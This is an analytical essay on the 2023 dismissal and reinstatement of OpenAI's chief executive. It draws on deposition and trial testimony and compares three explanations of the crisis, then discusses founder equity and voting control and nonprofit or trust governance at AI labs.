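In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said the proposal was made on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday, and that under it Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but he recalled her telling the other directors about it. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Sutskever said Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify.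 The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Toner replied publicly, "This part is false," saying that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* reproduces her post but overstates his testimony in saying that he identified her as the person who suggested the merger. He had said he did not know who made the first approach.

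At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever again confirmed that the directors had met Anthropic about a merger, and said he was "not excited" by it. His testimony doesn't settle the dispute with Toner, since he was repeating his own recollection. In another version, from 2023 press reports, Dario Amodei turned the board down. This could be the conversation Sutskever described, if Anthropic was interested at first and then decided the obstacles were too great.

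The directors' talks with Anthropic suggest that they had no plan for what to do if Murati would not support them. The talks are sometimes treated as evidence that the directors removed Altman to hand OpenAI to a competitor, but the directors had already appointed Murati, and in all the accounts the talks came after the dismissal and produced no agreement.

### How the directors handled it

Sutskever said in his deposition that "the process was rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience "in board matters". OpenAI's own lawyer had asked the question, and evidence of a clumsy board suited the company's account of events. Still, Sutskever was criticising a process he had helped lead.

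Sutskever called the dismissal rushed, although he had thought about it for a year. He had spent that year waiting for the votes, and he and the other directors do not seem to have used it to prepare a successor, an explanation for the staff or an approach to Microsoft. Apple, by contrast, had replacements ready when its board turned against Jobs.

The board's worst miscalculation was about Murati. The directors had relied heavily on her complaints about Altman and seem to have assumed that she would defend the decision she had helped to bring about. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and showed no interest in telling her team about her part in it. Field reported Toner's remark that Murati had waited to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to remain interim chief executive unless the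 board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would have done much to legitimise it.

Murati gave a different account, testifying that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her earlier complaints about Altman as "completely management related", which would mean she had criticised how he ran the company without necessarily wanting him gone. Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman makes this harder to accept.

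Her complaint about transparency also conflicts with a message she sent Altman on the Sunday night, in which she said the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She may have meant that they were not open with everyone else, and other witnesses agree with that. Nadella could not get clear answers from the directors he spoke to. Altman testified that the board gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

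The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Things Have Come To Light*, argues that these mistakes decided the outcome. He thinks the dismissal would have worked if the directors, along with Sutskever and Murati, had explained their reasons from the start, and that Murati could have become the permanent chief executive. The employees' letter gives this some support, because it attacked "the process" by which the board had acted and objected to Murati's replacement. It would also have been difficult to call the dismissal a coup if Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, had both backed a fuller explanation.

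But Mowshowitz is too confident that Altman would have stayed out if the board had handled the dismissal better. Better handling would probably have slowed the revolt and given the directors more time, but the employees would still have had a popular chief executive to lose and, by Sunday night, an offer of jobs elsewhere.

### The terms of Altman's return

The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. That morning they were discussing a board of five, and Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Later Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman checked names with Microsoft's executives. When one of them worried that Altman's future would depend on the "mercurial" Summers, Altman replied that he would accept it. He wrote, "it's bullshit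 but i want to save this."

OpenAI announced the agreement late that night. In time zones further east it was already 22 November, the date many accounts give for his reinstatement.

| Person | Position before the dismissal | Part in the dismissal | Position after the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Dismissed | Chief executive, no board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Lost his board seat, then resigned | President, no board seat |
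| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Voted for it, then changed sides | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Independent director | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Bret Taylor | None at OpenAI | None | Chairman of the board |
| Larry Summers | None at OpenAI | None | Director |

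Altman made three concessions. He and Brockman gave up their claim to board seats, he agreed to an investigation of his conduct, and he accepted D'Angelo on the board, although he had repeatedly insisted that everyone who voted to fire him should resign. D'Angelo had been a go-between during the weekend. On Sunday evening, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a new board arrangement. D'Angelo was also the only one of the four directors who could tell the new board firsthand why they had fired Altman.

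Witnesses differ on how independent the new board was. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director months earlier. As she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for that earlier vacancy. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

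Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people", according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). He said he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. The old directors did agree to invite him back, and Sutskever voted for it, but they agreed under the threat of losing almost the entire staff, and three of them gave up their seats as part of the deal. Altman was off the board for less than four months, regaining his seat in March 2024 when the investigation ended. Sutskever left OpenAI that May.

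## Three readings of the OpenAI crisis

People have explained Altman's dismissal and return in three main ways. On the ordinary-ouster reading, OpenAI's board removed a founder, as boards often do, and handled it badly. On the mission reading, this was a new kind of event because the directors owed their duty to a mission, not to investors, so comparisons with Apple and Uber are misleading. On the leverage reading, OpenAI's legal structure was new but made little difference because its investors and employees decided the outcome.

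Few people hold only one of these views, and Nadella's testimony supports two of them. But the three views lead to different expectations about the next crisis at a lab.

### An ordinary ouster, badly done

Nadella's "amateur city" remark was a complaint about the board's competence. Courthouse News reported that he thought Microsoft deserved a warning as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", and that he said "jealousies" may have been behind the decision. A large investor could make the same complaints about a clumsy board at any company. Within days of the settlement, Michael Wade and David Bach of the business school IMD similarly wrote of "an air of desperate amateurishness".

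Other investors also treated the dismissal as a familiar kind of event. Conway compared it with Apple's break with Jobs. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led an investor campaign to bring Altman back. Fried and Reiter themselves, however, favour the mission reading.

Clumsiness alone doesn't explain how Sam Altman, who held no shares, could reverse his own dismissal. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) offers an explanation, arguing that some chief executives have power because investors believe that they, and nobody else, can produce superior returns. Directors who share this belief doubt their own judgment when they disagree with the chief executive, and they worry that a quarrel would hurt the company. Shareholders who share it don't punish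 directors for giving way. An independent board may therefore have all the legal power it needs and still not use it.

A superstar doesn't need a large shareholding. Hamdani and Kastiel leave out founders with a majority of the votes, whose power doesn't depend on how talented people think they are. Their examples include Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix with 1.79% of its shares, and Jobs, who held less than 1% of Apple late in his second period there. In January 2024, a Delaware court quoted their article when it explained why Musk, who owned well under half of Tesla, counted as its controlling shareholder in a dispute over his pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

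According to Hamdani and Kastiel, this power has two limits. It ends when investors lose faith in the chief executive, and it protects misconduct only up to a point:

the chief executive is safe while the expected cost of the misconduct < the value that people think only this chief executive adds

If investors credit a chief executive with 5% of the company's value, they will put up with behaviour that they expect to cost 3% but not 8%. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of the company and starred in its advertisements. After his public remarks hurt sales, he lost his job as chief executive. When he later gave up the chairmanship too, the share price rose 11%.

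The theory fits the older technology cases fairly well. Hamdani and Kastiel note that concerns about misconduct at Uber began in 2014 but that investors did not seriously question Kalanick's leadership until 2017. WeWork's directors approved Neumann's private dealings with the company, and investors forced him out after the prospectus exposed those dealings. Apple's directors turned against Jobs when the Macintosh was selling badly.

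Hamdani and Kastiel wrote before the OpenAI crisis, so applying their argument to Altman is an inference. It is an appealing inference because it explains why Jobs stayed out in 1985 and Altman did not in 2023 without reference to nonprofits. OpenAI dismissed Altman while ChatGPT was a huge success. Once nearly all the staff had threatened to follow him, the expected cost of losing him was close to the value of the whole company, and an investor would have considered hardly any misconduct serious enough to outweigh that.

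The superstar reading has two difficulties. Hamdani and Kastiel mainly explain why boards fail to confront a superstar, whereas OpenAI's board did confront one. Its directors may have been less deferential because investors had not elected them, which would support the mission reading. Hamdani and Kastiel also admit that there is no clear test for identifying a superstar. If the only evidence that Altman was irreplaceable is that he won, the explanation is circular. One study they cite avoids this problem by measuring star status by business awards, and finds that shareholders side with management more often when the chief executive has won one.

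On the ordinary-ouster reading, a board that prepares properly should be able to remove a lab's chief executive for good. It would need a successor, an explanation for the staff and the support of the main investors, and removal would be much easier if the lab had fallen behind its competitors. Mowshowitz's view that the OpenAI directors could have succeeded by explaining themselves fits this reading. A board will probably tolerate a great deal from its chief executive while the lab is doing well, and it should matter little whether shareholders, a nonprofit or a trust chose the directors.

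### A board with a different duty

OpenAI had warned its investors that it might put its mission ahead of their money. Its founders set it up in 2015 to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment, but it capped investors' profits, and the company's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI told every investor that they could lose all their money and that it would be wise to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter reproduce these statements.

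During that weekend's argument between the executives and the board, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". For an ordinary board, he would obviously have been right. One director's reply that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission sounds much less strange coming from the director of a nonprofit, whether or not it was wise. A former director later said the dismissal was meant "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

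Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals". Investors can't replace them, and a company can't easily reward them for pursuing the mission, because benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors may do too much for the mission, and may harm both it and the investors as a result. This adds to the concern of most critics, who expect such directors to do too little.

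Their precedent for OpenAI is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever shares. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

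Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and researchers known for caring about safety later left. If the directors had been accountable to people with money at risk, they write, "we doubt either meltdown would have happened." This is one of the most direct statements of the mission reading.

Two companies are little evidence for a general claim, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter name Murati and Sutskever among the researchers who left, but both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety and that perhaps "they just did not like him". If so, OpenAI's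 structure allowed the directors to dismiss Altman for reasons other than its mission.

Hwang and Lund (2025) view nonprofit control more favourably, finding "prolonged economic success rather than rampant organizational inefficiency" at companies that nonprofits control. Fried and Reiter reply that the best-known examples lack OpenAI's built-in conflict. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey needs the company's profits to pay for a school, and the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk uses its income for research and other good causes. Investors in both companies want much the same thing as the controlling body. The reply is convincing, but it means nonprofit control endangers investors only where the mission conflicts with profit.

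Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's directors will cause another such crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose the present directors partly because they would behave differently from the old ones. Competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less for the public, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow over the longer run, because nobody can know what future directors will care about. Their forecast relies partly on the threat of departing engineers, which is also central to the leverage reading.

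They expect less trouble at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of the stockholders can end the trustees' power over the board. Time reported that investors and clients asked Anthropic around Thanksgiving 2023 whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, and that the company said no. The forecast now matters to more investors, since Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

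If the mission reading is right, the next crisis is most likely at a lab where investors cannot remove the directors. It might begin with a decision that looks irrational to anyone who assumes the board is trying to protect the company's value.

### Money and labour decide

Toner and McCauley had the legal power to remove Altman and found that it was not enough. In May 2024 they published an essay in The Economist, "AI firms mustn't govern themselves". They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure might be a model for others, but concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments should regulate the industry instead. As evidence of what had changed at OpenAI, they mentioned the departure of "senior safety-focused talent" after Altman's return, a passage that Fried and Reiter cite. Toner and McCauley had a personal reason to blame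 commercial pressure rather than their own handling of the dismissal, but they knew the board's position better than most outsiders.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023. He accepted that OpenAI's structure was rare, but thought it was easy to get around. As Matteo Gatti explains in a review on Jotwell, Tallarita pointed out that Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI but could hire Altman and his colleagues, which would have been much like "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A charter that restricts a company doesn't stop its researchers from taking their knowledge to another employer.

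Nadella's testimony also supports this account. He told the court he had offered Altman and Brockman jobs partly to stop them from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

Tallarita also argued that stricter rules would not solve the problem, because a company that completely ruled out putting profit first would raise less money than competitors that left the matter vague. He concluded that innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023).

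The most developed version of the leverage reading is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. It adapts an idea of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who asked why companies with social commitments tend to abandon them after they go public. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price and plans to raise profits by dropping the commitments. A shareholder who dislikes the plan will still sell if:

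gain from selling > chance that this shareholder's decision settles the outcome × how much the shareholder minds the damage

A hypothetical shareholder might gain $100 by selling and be willing to give up $10,000 to prevent the damage. If this shareholder's decision has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only $1 in expectation, so the shareholder sells. Directors who foresee this abandon the commitments themselves, before a bidder can replace the board. Hart and Zingales called this process "amoral drift".

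OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders of this kind, but both gave equity to employees and to large technology companies that supplied computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these groups "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain when profits rise, but they can also withhold something essential to the company. A small shareholder who sells does little harm, whereas a lab that loses its researchers or its computing power may not survive. The labs' founders had therefore guarded against shareholders when employees and computing suppliers posed the greater threat.

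On this account, OpenAI's structure did make the directors' position worse. They had no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily business, so they may not have realised how the staff and Microsoft would react. The chapter presents all this as a plausible reconstruction and says it "can only speculate" about what the directors were thinking. It also assumes that employees with valuable shares acted largely to protect them, though loyalty to Altman or anger at the board could also have led them to sign the letter.

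Events before and after the crisis partly support the drift argument. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it dropped from its mission statement the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return. In December 2024 it announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but still removed the cap on investors' profits. Commercial pressure ended the cap, but state officials preserved the nonprofit's control, so drift is not inevitable where a public authority is willing to intervene.

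If superstakeholders are the problem, changing what they own might help. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers share awards that grow when a lab meets safety targets and shrink after accidents. But such awards typically run for three years, while some of the harms might appear decades later, and few researchers would accept waiting that long to be paid.

On the leverage reading, a board that challenges a chief executive will lose if the chief executive has the support of the staff and the main compute partner, the company that supplies most of the lab's computing power. This would be true at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Directors who have learned from 2023 could give way before anyone votes, so there may be no visible crisis. Conversely, a chief executive who lost the researchers and the compute partner would be in serious danger even with a friendly board.

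### Where the readings disagree

The three readings partly answer different questions, so they can be compatible. OpenAI's unusual duty may explain why four directors felt free to act, the directors' inexperience may explain how they acted, and opposition from staff and Microsoft may explain why the ouster failed. The readings differ on which of these would have to change for a different result.

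A well-prepared dismissal at a lab under nonprofit or trust control would be the best test of the three readings. It would support the ordinary-ouster reading if the chief executive stayed out, the leverage reading if the staff and the compute partner forced a reversal despite the preparation, and the mission reading if the directors pressed on for the sake of the mission, knowing that the company might collapse. The OpenAI case can't settle which reading is best because the directors were badly prepared and faced a hostile staff at the same time.

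The existing cases can still provide evidence on five narrower points:

| Point | Favours the ordinary-ouster reading | Favours the mission reading | Favours the leverage reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's equity | Leaders with small stakes also keep or regain their jobs at shareholder-owned companies | Having no stake changes the dispute, because the board has no founder's votes to overcome and no shares to buy out | Employees' and investors' stakes protect the chief executive better than a personal stake would |
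| Nonprofit or trust control | Boards that shareholders elect make and reverse dismissals in much the same way | Boards that investors can't remove take risks with the company that other boards avoid | These boards keep their legal powers but give way under pressure |
| Compute partners | They behave like any other large investor | A board can defy them, because they can't replace its directors | They can stop a lab's work or hire its staff, so a board can't hold out against them |
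| Employees' leverage | Employees rebel against poor handling and would accept a dismissal that the board explained well | Employees support or oppose a dismissal according to what they think the mission requires | Employees protect their shares and prospects, however well the board explains itself |
| The reasons for removal | Boards give familiar reasons, such as dishonesty or bad management | Boards act on safety or the mission where investors' directors would not | The reasons have little effect on who wins |

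## Chief executives who own little of their company

Altman owned no shares in OpenAI when the board dismissed him in 2023, whereas Jobs, Kalanick and Neumann all had stakes that their opponents had to outvote or buy. In an ordinary company, a chief executive without a stake is probably easier to remove, but Altman's lack of shares mattered less than one might expect, and in one respect it may have helped him.

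### What shares do for a founder

Votes are the most important thing a founder gets from shares, because a majority can replace the directors.

Under Delaware law, shareholders can also inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, and they can sue directors on the company's behalf for breach of duty. Any officer whose position is in dispute can ask the court to rule on it, so a dismissed executive can challenge the dismissal without owning shares, but this only helps if the board broke its own rules.

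A stake also gives the two sides something to trade. SoftBank could offer to buy Neumann's shares, and Kalanick sold almost a third of his after Uber's investors settled with him.

A founder who leaves with a large stake loses money if the successor fails. This helps the board, because it gives the founder a reason not to damage the company when leaving. Founders of listed companies can avoid that risk by selling their shares, as Jobs did soon after he resigned from Apple.

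### Why the missing stake didn't decide the outcome in 2023

Shares in OpenAI's for-profit company would not have given Altman a vote on the nonprofit's directors. A venture capitalist told Fortune (2024) that a founder like Altman would typically still own 7% or more at that stage. Even if he had owned 30%, the same four directors could have dismissed him. Thompson's view that the lack of a stake contributed to the dismissal is only partly right, because nonprofit control would have exposed Altman to the board whatever he owned.

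A lawsuit would not have helped Altman much either. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors act in writing and without warning, so he would have struggled to show that the vote was invalid. Even a good case would have taken weeks, while the staff forced the board to negotiate within a weekend.

The directors, for their part, had no shares to buy from Altman, so they could not pay him to leave quietly as SoftBank had paid Neumann. Nor did he have any OpenAI shares that would lose value if he left and took the staff with him. For a founder who threatens to do that:

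cost of carrying out the threat = founder's stake × fall in the company's value

Suppose the company is worth $80 billion and would lose nearly all of that value if the staff left. A founder with 7% would lose about $5.6 billion by carrying out a threat to leave with them, so the board might reasonably doubt that the threat was serious. Altman would have lost no money by accepting the job and research team that Microsoft was offering him.

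This is an inference about incentives, and Altman may not have thought of it this way. People with shares also don't always act to protect them. Sutskever had equity in OpenAI, but he testified that he was not concerned about losing it that weekend.

### What Altman and his colleagues own

As far as is publicly known, Altman has never held OpenAI shares directly. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that he had one indirect interest, through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he joined full-time.

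In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7% of the company, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told employees there were no plans for a "giant equity stake", according to Fortune (2024). The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* reports that he still had no direct equity in May 2026, when a court filing in Musk's lawsuit set out his investments.

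The public may not see a full list of OpenAI's owners for some time. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public. In September, Altman said the company would not do so in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

Altman's colleagues have gained far more from OpenAI's shares than he has. Sutskever still had his $7 billion stake two years after he left, and Brockman has a stake too. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the company's staff at about 4,000 and Altman's salary at $76,000. At that average, stock-based compensation comes to roughly $6 billion in total. Unusually, then, OpenAI's chief executive has less direct interest in the share price than a newly hired engineer. Many of the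 people who threatened to resign in 2023 if Altman did not return had money at stake in the company's survival, although he had none.

### The fight over control in 2017 and 2018

In 2017, OpenAI's founders quarrelled about equity in a for-profit venture they were still discussing, which could raise more money than a charity. Musk, the largest donor, eventually gave about $38 million, according to PBS (2026), though he had first spoken of $1 billion. He thought his share of the new venture should reflect that he was the biggest backer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

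Ordinary investors would recognise this claim, since whoever puts in the most money usually gets the most shares. The other founders objected to the control that would come with them. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reported Altman's account of a conversation about what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while controlling it. Altman said Musk answered that control should perhaps pass to his children. Musk also repeatedly proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI.

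Altman's testimony needs some caution, because Musk was suing him and the two had once competed to be chief executive. Brockman's private notes are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, though Musk's lawyers used them to suggest greed. In September 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and in the same entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A federal judge quoted the entry when she sent the case to trial in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman evidently wanted freedom from Musk and a fortune, and he saw that the division of the shares would affect both.

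The talks failed, and Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, but the nonprofit kept control of it, so nobody could gain control by buying or earning shares. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control powerful AI. Nonprofit control fit that aim, but it also left Altman with no votes to use against the board in 2023.

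### Founders who did have votes

Emad Mostaque's departure from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, suggests that voting control might not have saved Altman. Mostaque, a co-founder, resigned as chief executive and director in March 2024. He wrote afterwards that he held the controlling shares and had chosen to leave because power in AI was becoming too concentrated. He also had other reasons to leave, as the company was short of money, an investor had called for his resignation the previous autumn, and several of the researchers who had developed Stable Diffusion had just left. The chief operating officer and the chief technology officer became interim joint chief executives.

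If Mostaque's account of his votes is right, nobody could have outvoted him, just as nobody could have outvoted Neumann at WeWork. It is unclear how far Mostaque was pressured to leave. A lab that needs both expensive computing and scarce researchers can become very difficult to run, even with complete legal control.

The 2026 attempt to remove Matt Mullenweg, the founder and chief executive of Automattic, failed. Automattic owns the blogging service WordPress.com and the social network Tumblr. On 9 September its six-member board voted to put him on leave. Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, describes a board made up largely of people who had mentored him for years. Mullenweg told staff that he had voted against the decision and that colleagues had "conspired" behind his back. He was back in control 33 hours later,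 and the three directors who had tried to sideline him were gone, along with the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer.

Neither side has explained the attempt or how Mullenweg reversed it. A person familiar with asset manager BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg, "That makes no sense to us." The obvious explanation is that Mullenweg controlled a majority of the votes. Unless a Delaware company's charter forbids it, shareholders with enough votes can remove directors in writing, without a meeting, so a founder with a majority could replace a board in an afternoon. The speed of the reversal fits this explanation, but the directors could have reached a settlement just as quickly.

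Mullenweg does not seem to have needed a staff revolt. His legal fight with WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites, had already divided Automattic, and 159 employees had left over it. At least one large investor learned of the board's vote from the news. Altman could not have returned without the support of his staff and investors. If Mullenweg did use a majority of the votes, his case is good evidence that shares can protect an unpopular founder, at least while the company can manage without new money and the people who disagree.

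### Votes without much equity at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders own small stakes in the company but hold a great many votes. Its October 2026 IPO filing lists seven co-founders with nearly equal holdings of about 240 million shares each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimates that each owns about 1.4% of the company and that together they own about 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has slightly fewer shares than most of the others. An earlier report put his stake at about 2%, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* called one of the smallest for a founder taking a company public in recent decades.

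Standard super-voting shares would have suited these founders badly. At ten votes a share, their combined 10% stake would give them a narrow majority of the votes, but each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the shares they gave away converted to one vote each, the founders would hold 2% of the equity and about 17% of the votes.

Anthropic's solution was to separate votes from equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company belonging to the seven founders will hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on Anthropic's profits. New share issues cannot dilute it. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain members of the founders' company.

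A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Without a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Amodei needs three of his co-founders on his side, and four of them could use the share against him, so he has much less personal power than Musk has at SpaceX.

Even if the founders were united, they could not elect most of the directors with the Class F share, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and says that they and the employees could together overrule the trust. If so, Amodei's job depends much more on his standing with his colleagues than on his 1.4% stake.

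### Whether a chief executive should have a stake

Some people think a frontier lab's chief executive is safer without equity. The lab may have to delay a profitable model because it is dangerous, and a chief executive with billions of dollars in its shares would lose a lot of money by delaying it. Altman seems to have made a version of this argument. An anonymous source told Fortune in 2024 that he had resisted investors who wanted him to take a stake. He reportedly told them they shouldn't invest if they did not understand his "intrinsic motivation" to build helpful AI.

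Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, both told employees that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake, according to Fortune (2024). Their concern was reasonable too, because a chief executive who shares the owners' gains and losses has a reason to care about wasted money and bad deals. But it is hard to decide which owners should matter at OpenAI, because the investors want a return and the nonprofit is supposed to put its mission first. A large grant of shares would tie Altman more closely to the investors.

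Altman's other investments make it hard to say he has no financial motives. The court filing showed that he had stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. He also had a stake in the chipmaker Cerebras. By the end of 2025 he had sold his shares in Reddit, another OpenAI partner. Those shares were worth over $600 million on the day Reddit went public.

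Helion shows the conflict most clearly. Altman acknowledged at the trial that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, GeekWire reported. Until recently he did this while chairing Helion's board. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to make his own investments more valuable. Altman denied it. He testified that he stays out of discussions where he might have a conflict of interest, according to Outlook Business.

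Equity in OpenAI would reduce such a conflict but would not remove it. Leaving aside taxes and the supplier's costs, for each extra dollar that a lab pays a supplier:

chief executive's gain = share of the supplier − share of the lab

A hypothetical chief executive who owned 20% of a supplier and none of the lab would gain 20 cents from each extra dollar the lab paid the supplier. Owning 7% of the lab would only reduce that gain to 13 cents. Keeping the chief executive out of decisions about the supplier would help more than granting them shares in the lab, provided the board can check that they stay out.

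Anthropic's founders own shares but have promised to give most of them away. The 20% of his shares that Amodei could keep is worth about $2.8 billion at the price investors paid in the company's spring 2026 funding round, so he would still have a strong interest in profit.

A stake that a chief executive earns over several years would also give the board a milder sanction than dismissal, because the directors could withhold part of it. OpenAI's directors could not do this with Altman in 2023 because he had no shares, and cutting his small salary would hardly have troubled him given his other investments.

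## Control by a nonprofit or a trust

In 2023, investors in OpenAI's business could not vote on the nonprofit directors who controlled it. This made it easier for four directors to dismiss the chief executive, but it also left them without shareholders who had elected them and might defend them.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI's founders set up the parent organisation in December 2015 as a corporation without shares, which its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) calls a "non-stock corporation". According to Piedmont Exedra, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified at the Musk trial that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs.

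Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, a majority of the directors could appoint and remove directors. Tax filings from that year list three directors: Altman, Musk and an OpenAI employee named Chris Clark. It is unclear who chose them, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, but they could then choose others. Altman was therefore one of the first people to hold the power that four directors used against him in 2023. Those four could remove any colleague from the board, including the chairman, without needing a reason, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article.

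The nonprofit controlled a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms, according to a chart that Fortune (2023) reviewed. Investors could make a profit of at most 100 times their investment, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

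The nonprofit's directors also had "full management control" of the business, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring and whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee. The directors did not have to work through a second board.

The directors' duty to the mission, which OpenAI had warned investors came before profit, allowed some decisions that would be very strange at an ordinary company. OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The directors could therefore have decided never to sell it. The OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close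 to AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes both commitments.

### A board without voters

OpenAI's investors learned of Altman's dismissal when everyone else did. One told Fortune anonymously that nobody had kept them informed. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing the board, but investors could not call a shareholders' meeting to replace the board.

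OpenAI's directors had no large shareholders to support them, whereas Kalanick's opponents at Uber were large shareholders themselves. Large shareholders can put money into a company during a crisis, reassure staff that it will survive and help find a successor. The only people with a large financial interest in OpenAI were its employees and investors, and most of them wanted Altman back.

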